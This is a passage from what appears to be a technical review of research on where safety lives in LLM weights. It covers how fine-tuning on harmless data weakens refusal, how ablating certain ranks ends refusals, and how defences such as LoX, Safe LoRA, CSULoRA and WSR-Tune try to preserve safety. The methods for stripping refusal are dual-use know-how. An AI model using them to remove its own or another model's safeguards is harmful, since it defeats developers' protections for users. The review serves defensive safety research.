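The projection tests can find a safety subspace only if safety makes up a large part of the updates that supply the candidate directions. The alignment updates mix safety with a great deal of other learning, including mathematics. GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.21 in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.47 in the aligned version, and from 0.05 to 0.20 for Llama-2-7B. Since these updates taught mathematics, it is unsurprising that directions taken from them also help with more mathematics.

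The safety updates were meant to avoid this, but they added little safety. Safety tuning lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B from 4.27 to 3.54 and that of Llama-3.2-1B from 4.13 to 3.41. Meta's own alignment brought Llama-2-7B down to 1.74. Harmful fine-tuning after the safety tuning raised the two models' scores by only 0.30 and 0.38, so there was little safety for it to remove. The safety update therefore isolates safety training better than the alignment update, which mixes it with much else, but its effect on safety is weaker.

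Ponkshe and colleagues partly address this by repeating the tests on a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. They found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the results are specific to one method of safety training, but this check covers only one small model.

Harmfulness scores also varied little in the Qwen models, from about 1.3 to 2.2. If every answer scored either 1 or 5, the rise from 1.30 to 2.12 in Qwen2.5-7B would mean that harmful answers increased from 8% to 28%. On the same assumption, a difference of 0.1 between two projections would mean about 13 more harmful answers out of 500. The tables include no margins of error. Harmful fine-tuning also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score above the base model's 1.90, so it must have done more than undo alignment. Scores varied much more in Llama-2-7B,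 where the leading alignment directions showed their clearest extra effect on harmfulness.

Mathematics was the only useful task tested. It should have been one of the easier tasks to separate from safety, because it has a distinctive format and little to do with judging requests. A filter that fails on mathematics would probably do no better on customer service or medical advice, which supports Ponkshe and colleagues' argument. However, their overlap scores describe only one pair of tasks and may not apply to useful training in general.

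### Output directions and input directions

All the projections and overlaps in the weight experiments use output directions. An update can be specific to harmful requests because of the inputs it responds to, even if its outputs lie along directions that every task uses.

Suppose an alignment update is a 2×2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and a mathematics update is one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both produce outputs only along the first axis, so the overlap between their output directions is 1, and projecting the mathematics update onto the alignment update's output direction leaves it unchanged. But the alignment update responds only to the second input coordinate and the mathematics update only to the first, so a projection on the input side would separate them completely.

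This is plausible, since the safety update in Jain and colleagues' artificial model was selective on the input side. Ponkshe and colleagues' results don't settle the question. A test of input directions would need the same controls they used, and might fail as well.

### Necessary for refusal, but not exclusive to it

Wei and colleagues ended most refusals without losing accuracy by removing certain ranks from the weights, which shows that refusal depends on those ranks. Other behaviours may depend on them too, so the result is compatible with the projection tests of Ponkshe and colleagues, which found no subspace that belongs to safety alone.

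The two studies also derived their directions from different data. Wei and colleagues used a layer's outputs while the model refuses, which include anything refusal relies on, even if the model learned it in pre-training. Ponkshe and colleagues used the change that alignment made to the weights. A pre-trained direction that helps the model recognise a crime could be essential for refusal but hardly appear in that change. Some of the largest changes from alignment may also have been for tone or formatting.

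The studies also intervened differently, one by removing components from a finished model and the other by filtering the weight changes from later training. Removing a component could end refusal even if protecting it from fine-tuning would not preserve refusal, because fine-tuning can apparently weaken refusal by changing other weights.

The two studies agree where their methods overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't exclude the directions that ordinary answers need, so their candidate safety directions correspond to the leading directions that Wei and colleagues had already found to be entangled with utility. Neither study projected later updates away from the isolated ranks, which would be the most direct way to connect their results.

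Li and colleagues add a condition that neither study tested, which they call convergent identifiability. They argue that a safety region should contain the same weights whichever harmful requests researchers use to find it, and that changing it should change safety but leave other abilities alone. One method they tested selects whole rows or columns of the weight matrices. Of the weights it selected for at least one of ten datasets, it selected 48% to 62% for all ten. This overlap fell to 14% to 19% when they excluded the weights important for utility. For a method that selects weights within LoRA updates, the overlap was 39% on Llama-3-8B and 1% on Mistral-7B. So the weights that seem specific to safety also depend most on the choice of data. Li and colleagues leave open whether no well-defined region exists or current methods can't find it.

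### Continuing searches for a safety subspace

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point rebuttal of Ponkshe and colleagues, but several groups still work with some version of a safety subspace. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It accepts that safety and utility directions overlap substantially in both weights and activations, but proposes describing the weights in different coordinates to make it easier to separate safety-critical parts from those that adapt to a task. On this view, the overlap results partly from the coordinates researchers use.

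*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) makes a similar argument about activations. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It proves that if activations are sparse combinations of such features plus noise, a search among the features can recover the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a direct search in the original activations can't. But the proof defines the safety subspace as the span of the features relevant to safety, so it assumes that such features exist and doesn't show that they are irrelevant to everything else.

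In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) build their subspace from gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest. In aligned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven or eight billion weights, the singular values of safety gradients fell off faster than those of mathematics and code gradients. A single safety example was enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

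The low rank of safety gradients may have little to do with safety itself. Refusals resemble each other much more than solutions to mathematics problems do, so a set of refusals should produce similar gradients. A fairer comparison would use another stereotyped response, such as always answering with the same greeting. Zhang and colleagues also found that safety and utility gradients are often negatively correlated. Gradients in perpendicular subspaces would be uncorrelated, so the two must share directions and pull the weights opposite ways along them. The safety subspace may well be small, but this evidence doesn't suggest that it is separate from utility.

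*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also distinguishes between a subspace being small and being separate. It uses curvature to define a subspace as the directions in which a small change to the weights most damages a behaviour. A random update to a model with billions of weights would almost certainly miss a low-dimensional subspace of this kind, so unrelated fine-tuning should be harmless, but real fine-tuning systematically departs from this prediction. Safety could therefore depend on very few directions and still be easy to damage, if ordinary training tends to move the weights along them.

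A defence called GuardSpace most directly challenges the claim that making a fine-tuned model less harmful lowers its task performance proportionally. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with GuardSpace's projection gave a harmful score of 3.6% and a task accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 52.0% and 28.6% without the projection. GuardSpace may have lost so little accuracy because it constrains the update during training, so the model can learn the task along the remaining directions, whereas the filter of Ponkshe and colleagues removes parts of a finished update. However, the chosen projection was compared only with no projection, and a random projection of the same size would be needed to show whether the choice of directions was responsible.

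## Fine-tuning experiments: how later training weakens safety

Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning still weakened refusal almost as much when they froze the few weights that refusal depends on. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusal without changing those weights, so their small number explains at most some of refusal's brittleness.

### Loss of refusal after training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) brought attention to the problem. It showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat could become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The damage depended on the training settings, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it differed between categories of harm.

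Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for only 25 steps. The attack success rate (ASR), as graded by another language model, rose from 6% to 75% in Llama and from 7% to 64% in Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand, on about 10,000 refusals, lowered the ASR to 0% in both models, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised it to 60% in Llama and 68% in Qwen.

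Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of utility as mild. This is fair for Qwen, whose score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 74% to 70%. Llama's score fell from 69% to 55%, losing almost a third of its margin over guessing. The Qwen result is therefore clearer evidence that refusal is more fragile than other abilities.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken safety because some examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. To test this, Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. The attack success rate in the Llama models still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second way of selecting examples gave 62% to 71%. Harmless examples that push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones can make the damage worse, but it also happens without them.

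The effect varies a lot between models and tasks. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5, but that of Llama-3.2-3B only from 1.11 to 1.38. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a higher ASR in LLaMA-2 and Mistral after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code. Zhang and colleagues found that the ASR kept rising with more passes through mathematics and code data, but less than with harmful data.

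Recent work examines which harmless training examples weaken a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrites harmless instructions so that an aligned model tends to refuse them, then trains the model to answer them. It aims to find out when this training also leads the model to answer harmful requests.

The exact size of these increases is uncertain. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly unimportant changes to the fine-tuning setup led to surprisingly large differences in safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions can change with the benchmark and the grader. A difference of a few points between two methods therefore means little, but an increase from 7% to 64% is hard to attribute to the choice of setup, benchmark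 or grader.

### Freezing the weights that matter most for refusal

Wei and colleagues ranked the individual weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by their importance for refusals. They froze the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca examples. The ASR in ordinary use was:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
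| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing the top 10% of weights by importance for refusals made no difference. This result is the most informative because the weights that best separated refusal from utility in the removal test came from roughly the top 5%, so the freeze should have protected nearly all of them.

Freezing 67% of the weights reduced the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on 10 examples from 0.53 to 0.23. After 100 examples, it reduced the ASR only from 0.94 to 0.89, which could be chance in a test with 100 requests. Even the larger reduction doesn't show that the choice of weights mattered, because freezing two thirds of a model probably slows its learning whichever weights are frozen. The published results don't include a run with the same share of weights frozen at random, which would have tested this.

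The remaining third is still about two billion weights. LoRA can also weaken refusal, and it trains far fewer weights than that, so fine-tuning had plenty left to change.

Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning may build new routes around the frozen weights, a hypothesis they take from earlier work by Lee and colleagues. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal score for refusing is higher than its score for answering, and the scores are currently 3 and 2. Freezing the weights behind the refusal score keeps it at 3, but training can use other weights to raise the answering score to 4. The model then answers, although the original refusal mechanism is intact. Wei and colleagues did not look for such routes in the fine-tuned model.

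They also froze individual weights rather than ranks, which they considered difficult to freeze with their method. A rank-one component generally involves every weight in its matrix, so freezing some weights doesn't keep the component fixed. Projecting each training step away from the chosen output directions would be a comparable test, and several proposed defences work similarly.

### Whether fine-tuning erases refusal or overrides it

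Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that fine-tuning overrides refusal. They converted a model's hidden state after each layer into scores for possible next words, then compared the highest score among refusal words with the highest among words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

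Refusal was also easy to restore. Training on 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 safety examples did so after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the ASR from 60% to 2% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 86% to 35% in a version with only 256 extra safety examples.

A model could hardly learn from ten examples which requests are harmful, so it must still have had that knowledge. However, much of that knowledge probably came from pre-training, so keeping it doesn't show that the model also kept what safety training added. Multiple-choice scores mostly stayed stable during the recovery, but they don't measure whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

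The causal test in the same study is weaker than it appears. Guo and colleagues copied hidden states from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. But only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow that layer, so the copied state already contains the result of almost all the original model's computation for the first word. Copying it would therefore restore close to 100% of the margin wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

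### Random changes and the safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how refusal responds to random changes in the weights. They picked a random direction d and scaled it so that its part in each layer had the same norm as that layer's weights. They then tested models with weights

θ + αd,

where θ stands for the original weights. At α = 0.1, for example, the change is 10% of the size of the weights. For each of 20 steps along the direction, they measured the ASR on 80 harmful requests by matching refusal phrases.

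All four chat models, from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families, kept refusing after small changes to their weights. With larger changes, the attack success rate (ASR) rose almost like a step. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusal holds the safety basin. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them. The models reportedly still wrote fluently where the ASR was high, so garbled text probably doesn't explain the rise.

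Refusal survives random changes to the weights but not 25 steps of training on harmless data. By a rough calculation for Qwen2.5-7B, the size of the changes doesn't explain this difference. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's average safety score stayed at 0.9 or higher after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 was added to its weights. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005. If they trained with Adam or one of its variants, as most researchers do, each step would usually change a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so 25 steps would change it by at most about 0.00125, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. The studies used different test requests and possibly different versions of the model, but the comparison suggests that the direction of a change matters much more than its size.

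This also limits what a basin can guarantee. The same 2025 study uses the distance the weights have moved to derive a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning. A standard bound of this type, for a score averaged over Gaussian noise, has to allow for movement in the worst possible direction. If the score is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 once the weights have moved a total distance of 0.004. By comparison, the noise moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 250.

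Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of fine-tuning and found that it left the basin, but they fine-tuned on harmful examples, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmless data. The plots also don't allow a comparison of distances, because α = 1 means the complete update on the fine-tuning axis but a change as large as the weights themselves on the random axis. And the basin is defined as the region where the model refuses, so finding an unsafe model outside it doesn't explain how fine-tuning made the model unsafe.

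VISAGE is a proposed score for predicting which models will lose refusal most easily. It is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (ASR) over random changes of up to half the weights' norm. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73, and Llama-2 remained slightly safer after fine-tuning, but two models are too few to establish the prediction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) instead tracks how far training has moved the weights along directions associated with unsafe behaviour.

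### Curvature as a route into sensitive directions

A random change to the weights would have almost no component along a small set of sensitive directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes why fine-tuning moves the weights along such directions even when it starts out perpendicular to them.

The argument measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's answers. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. The argument has three main assumptions:

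- **Low rank:** F has a few large eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors span a small sensitive subspace. The matrix P projects onto it.
- **Perpendicular start:** The gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in this subspace at first, so Pg ≈ 0.
- **Curvature coupling:** If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, PHg is clearly different from zero.

The main proof also assumes that the model starts out refusing exactly as its developer intended, though a weaker condition is enough.

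Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights after training time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term doesn't enter the sensitive subspace but the second does, so movement into the subspace grows with t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴.

A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the first gradient doesn't change the weight that safety depends on. The safety loss is ½λy², so only y matters for safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the steepest descent is exactly along x, so a developer who checked only the first gradient would conclude that the training was safe. But as x grows, the term cxy begins to push y away from zero. Early in training, after time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. The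 safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times as large.

The published proof doesn't fully establish the t⁴ law. It approximates the safety loss with an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, which is of order t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could cancel the predicted loss. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The law might hold more generally under stronger assumptions.

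The paper's claim that alignment loss is inevitable applies only where the curvature coupling exists. Nobody appears to have measured this coupling in a language model, and according to the paper, calculating it would take too much computation. The paper's experiments also did not test whether safety loss grows with t⁴.

Guo and colleagues tested the low-rank assumption by estimating F from 100 safe answers, one weight matrix at a time. The eigenvalues fell steeply, but part of this result was guaranteed, because a matrix estimated from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues. In their comparison with ordinary questions, the largest eigenvalue made up, on average, 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. As with the safety gradients, the similarity of refusals to one another could account for some of the difference.

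Guo and colleagues also found that, in the final layer's MLP output matrix, fine-tuning raised the largest curvature eigenvalue elevenfold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. They see this sharper curvature as the reason refusal fails, but it may be partly a result of the failure. Their estimate uses the gradients of fixed refusals, which tend to grow as the model becomes less likely to refuse. That effect wouldn't explain why the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell.

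*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also tests whether an update's overlap with sensitive directions predicts harm. Its overlap score is ΔθᵀFΔθ, calculated in compressed form from the finished update. With full fine-tuning, datasets of bad medical or financial advice generally had higher scores than ordinary datasets, and they made the models more harmful. However, one set of 100 Alpaca examples, chosen for its similarity to harmful data, caused substantial harm without a clearly higher score. The score also increases with the size of an update, not only with its alignment to sensitive directions. Most importantly, a high score at the end of training doesn't show that curvature moved the update into the sensitive directions, because the update could have overlapped with them from the first step.

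Some evidence suggests that the fine-tuning gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start. Ponkshe and colleagues found that updates from mathematics training overlapped with alignment updates more than chance would predict, and Zhang and colleagues found that safety and utility gradients often oppose each other. Guo and colleagues found that even the examples least like harmful data damaged safety, which is more consistent with the curvature account. However, a gradient can be unlike harmful gradients without being perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.

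### Whether intruder dimensions weaken refusal

Loss of refusal resembles forgetting, and *Unforgotten Safety* treats it as forgetting. Since intruder dimensions cause some forgetting, they might also weaken refusal. No published study appears to have measured refusal while scaling intruder dimensions up or down. There also appears to be no published study that compares the safety of LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal task performance and reports the singular values.

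*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* comes closest to connecting intruder dimensions with harmfulness. Its overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA, and the paper suggests that intruder dimensions might have made the score unreliable. This is a possible explanation for a failed prediction, not evidence that intruder dimensions cause harm, and the paper does not report how many there were.

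Guo and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the two methods on harmless data, with LoRA at r = 32:

| Model and training | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
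| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning did far more damage to refusal, although it rarely produces intruders. Unless these runs were unusual, refusal can collapse without intruders. The LoRA results for Qwen also suggest this. With a similar learning rate and the same scaling rule, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in only about 1% of Qwen2.5-7B's matrices at ranks up to 128. Yet LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 0% to 21% in the Qwen model with 256 extra safety examples.

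The comparison isn't enough to conclude that LoRA is inherently safer. Guo and colleagues don't report how well each model learned from Alpaca, and full fine-tuning seems to have changed the models much more, judging by the MMLU scores. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama scored only slightly above guessing.

The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* has a similar problem, because LoRA ran for three epochs and full fine-tuning for one, at the same learning rate, and the paper reports no task scores. After training on 100 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more harmful with LoRA than with full fine-tuning (3.63 compared with 3.42), while Llama-3.2-3B was slightly less harmful (1.10 compared with 1.38).

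*SaLoRA* (2025) found that training on harmless data with LoRA, DoRA or PiSSA weakened refusal. All three methods can create intruders, but the results don't separate the effect of intruders from that of the rest of the update. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compare LoRA with full fine-tuning as ways to add refusal to a model, so they provide little evidence about how later training removes it.

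### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test could use Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because LoRA produced many intruder dimensions in Mistral models and few in Qwen models. Researchers would train both on the same harmless mathematics data, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, at several learning rates. At checkpoints with equal mathematics accuracy, they would compare the attack success rate, the size of the update, and the number and strength of the intruders. They should count intruders relative to the aligned model, not the base model, to exclude changes from the original safety training.

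The next step would be to scale down the intruder dimensions, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did, and measure refusal as well as forgetting. Shrinking any part of the update moves the model back towards its aligned version and may restore some refusal, so the experiment would need two controls. One would shrink other parts of the update by the same total norm. The other would shrink the whole update until mathematics accuracy falls as much as it does when the intruder dimensions are scaled down.

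Conversely, they could add a single random component to the aligned model without fine-tuning it. Increasing the component's strength past the threshold where an intruder direction appears would show whether the attack success rate rises at that point. Xie and Alanwar calculate the singular directions at each strength from a small core matrix instead of decomposing the full matrix every time, which would make this test computationally practical.

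Because safety scores vary so much, the experiment would need several random seeds, more than one set of harmful requests, and a grader that can distinguish compliance from broken text. It should also include harmless requests, to show whether the altered models simply refuse everything.

If shrinking the intruder dimensions restored more refusal than shrinking other parts of the update by the same amount, at equal mathematics accuracy, the intruder dimensions would be a specific cause of safety loss under LoRA. If both restored refusal equally, the intruder dimensions would matter only because they add to the size of the update.

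## Trials of defences that protect a low-rank safety subspace

Several groups have built defences on the idea that safety depends on a few weight directions. Trials of these defences also test that idea, since protecting the right directions should preserve refusal and still let a model learn a new task. But any defence that weakens fine-tuning will preserve some refusal. To show that the choice of directions matters, researchers need to compare the defence with an equally strong constraint on random directions, or with shrinking the whole update.

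### Strengthening the safety update before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control how other people fine-tune them, so it has to make them robust in advance. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this by exaggerating the largest changes that safety training made. LoX stands for low-rank extrapolation, and it has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update ΔW_align for each matrix.
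2. Compute the SVD of ΔW_align.
3. Find the smallest number k of leading components that, added to the base model, bring the attack success rate (ASR) to within one percentage point of the aligned model's.
4. Strengthen those k components by a factor of 1 + α and leave the others unchanged.

The new weights are

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αP_kΔW_align,

where P_k projects onto the k leading output directions of ΔW_align. Perin and colleagues call the span of these directions the safety subspace. If ΔW_align had singular values 4, 2 and 1, then k = 1 and α = 1.25 would change them to 9, 2 and 1.

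They trained their own aligned models from LLaMA-2-7B, using direct preference optimisation on 22,500 to 65,600 examples. For the model with the most safety training, k was 6, so adding six rank-one components per matrix to the base model was enough to bring the ASR down to about zero. This is good evidence that a small part of the alignment update can produce refusal, but it doesn't show that this part affects only refusal.

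To measure how later fine-tuning affects the safety subspace, Perin and colleagues compare two ratios:

R_align = ‖P_kΔW_align‖_F / ‖ΔW_align‖_F

R_ft = ‖P_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖_F / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖_F,

where ΔW_ft is the update from later fine-tuning. Each is the square root of an energy-kept ratio. After training on GSM8K, R_ft/R_align was below 1 for every model, and models with a higher value tended to lose less safety. The team concludes that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the leading components of the alignment update.

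But adding an unrelated update would also lower the ratio. For the model with 65,600 safety examples, R_ft was 0.22, 0.37, 0.53 and 0.76 at k = 10, 100, 500 and 2,000. A random update with 1.45 times the norm of the alignment update would give the same values to two decimal places. For the model with 22,500 examples, a random update with about 2.2 times the norm fits almost as well. So the fine-tuning may only have diluted the alignment update, and more safety training may have helped by making that update larger.

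LoX worked well in several tests. For the model with the most safety training, it reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on Dolly from 52% to 7%, on Alpaca from 32% to 9%, and on GSM8K from 11% to 0%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.6 points. LoX was less effective on Mistral-7B, where it reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca by just three points.

LoX also lowered the helpfulness score of the same LLaMA-2 model before any fine-tuning, from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5. In published examples, the model refuses with just "No" or "None". At a higher α, the model produced nonsense. The ASR counts only answers with the highest harmfulness score, so nonsense would count as safe.

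### Projecting or shrinking the fine-tuning update

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) was an early attempt to correct a LoRA update after training. It also takes its directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. If a matrix's LoRA update differs too much from those directions, Safe LoRA projects the update onto them.

Later tests of Safe LoRA by other groups had mixed results. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 19,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful answers. Safe LoRA reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 49% to 4% in Gemma-3-4B, with no loss of utility. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ASR was 62% with Safe LoRA and 61% without a defence. The team used the same default threshold for both models, so a different setting might have worked better for Llama.

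CSULoRA, their own method, shrinks parts of the update instead of removing them. For each matrix, it does the following:

1. Take the alignment update's leading output directions and leading input directions, keeping enough of each to hold 95% of its squared norm.
2. Split the LoRA update into four parts, according to whether its outputs and its inputs lie inside or outside these two subspaces.
3. Keep the part that lies inside both, and multiply each of the others by 1/(1 + λ).
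4. Approximate the result by a matrix of the original LoRA rank, so that it fits the existing adapter.

For a part with squared norm E,

λ = E / (E_in + 0.05E_total),

where E_in is the squared norm of the part inside both subspaces and E_total is that of the whole update. A part that is large compared with the inside part therefore shrinks more. If all four parts were equally large, λ would be 0.83 for each of the outside parts. They would shrink to 55% of their size and the whole update to 69%.

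An even split is plausible. In the LLaMA-2 model with the most safety training, 2,000 output directions held about 93% of the alignment update's squared norm, and most of the matrices have 4,096 output directions. If the alignment updates in these smaller models are similarly spread out, each of the two subspaces contains about half of the directions. Neither subspace would then be low-rank in any useful sense, and CSULoRA's effect on a typical update would be close to shrinking it moderately.

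CSULoRA reduced the attack success rate from 60.6% to 1.7% in Llama and from 48.9% to 1.4% in Gemma. The Llama model kept only 60% of its gain in instruction following, while the Gemma model scored slightly higher than it did without the defence. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not test reducing the whole update uniformly, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from treating the four parts differently.

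### Keeping the response to harmful prompts unchanged

Null-space defences start from a model's activations instead of its alignment update. Let the columns of X be the input vectors to a weight matrix W for a set of harmful prompts. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW and ΔWX = 0, the matrix's outputs for those prompts stay the same. If every updated matrix meets this condition, the inputs to each subsequent layer also stay the same, so the whole model processes those prompts as it did before fine-tuning.

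A defence can enforce this by replacing ΔW with ΔW(I − P), where P is the projection onto the span of X. Suppose the only harmful input is (1, 1) and the update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The projected update has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0). It maps (1, 1) to zero, so it no longer changes the output for the harmful input, but it still maps (1, −1) to (1, 0), as the original update did.

The inputs for a large set of prompts usually span almost the whole space, so removing all of those directions would leave almost nothing to train. A practical defence therefore protects only the leading directions, and the protection is approximate. Inputs from ordinary prompts also lie partly along these leading directions, so removing them can interfere with learning.

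SaLoRA, which is related to the null-space defence GuardSpace, combines a fixed safety module with task-specific starting values for the adapter. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that SaLoRA reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 41% in Llama but raised it from 49% to 55% in Gemma. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, SaLoRA left models less safe than ordinary LoRA in most comparisons. Both groups were comparing SaLoRA with their own method and ran it with preset options, so these results may underestimate it.

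*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* applies a similar constraint to the gradients during training, removing the part of each task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradients. If the only safety gradient were (1, 0) and the task gradient were (−2, 3), training would use (0, 3). This is practical because the safety gradients have low rank, so a few directions can represent them and the task can use all the others.

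### Freezing weights in different coordinates

Freezing individual weights, as Wei and colleagues did, doesn't keep a whole direction fixed. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* proposes WSR-Tune, which changes the coordinates before freezing anything:

1. Run harmful prompts and refusals through the model, and collect each layer's input vectors as the columns of H.
2. Compute HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ, so that the columns of U are the input directions, ordered by how strongly these texts use them.
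3. Rewrite each weight matrix as W̃ = WU. Each entry of W̃ is the response of one output to one of these input directions.
4. Measure how sensitive the loss on refusals is to each entry, freeze the most sensitive 10% and train the rest.

After training on GSM8K, WSR-Tune reduced the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20.8% to 6.9%, while accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. The average covers plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The model refused every plain request even without the defence, so the experiment tests whether WSR-Tune helps the model resist jailbreaks after mild damage, not whether it prevents refusal from collapsing.

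To show how much the new coordinates contributed, the same study also tested freezing the most sensitive weights in the ordinary coordinates. This reduced the average ASR to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. It achieved 84% of the full method's reduction in ASR, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The remaining difference of 2.3 points may be mostly noise. In another test, the researchers reordered the outputs of each matrix and flipped some of their signs, which shouldn't change the method because it only relabels the frozen and trainable entries. The ASR was 8.4% instead of 6.9%, which suggests that two equivalent runs can differ by 1.5 points.

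The choice of coordinates mattered much more in a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves. Fine-tuning without a defence gave an average ASR of 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the weights reduced this to 34.0% in the ordinary coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones, a gap too large to dismiss as noise of the size seen in the other model.

The choice of frozen entries may not explain the gap. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 1% of the entries worked as well as freezing 10%. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate, so rotating the coordinates changes the training even if nothing is frozen. A run in the rotated coordinates with no frozen entries would measure this effect, and a run with randomly chosen frozen entries would show whether the selection matters.

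### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

The opposite approach is to let fine-tuning damage refusal and repair it afterwards. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, do this by adding a low-rank change to the fine-tuned weights:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, until it no longer refuses.
2. Subtract the damaged copy's weights from the aligned model's to get a safety vector, δ_safe.
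3. Run 128 harmful requests and the aligned model's refusals through the model, and take the SVD of each layer's normalised outputs.
4. Project δ_safe onto the leading output directions, and add the result to the model that needs repair.

The method uses the distribution of the singular values to choose how many directions to keep in each layer. It can also give the leading directions extra weight. The published formula applies that weight twice, so a weight of 2.5 for the leading direction multiplies its contribution by 6.25.

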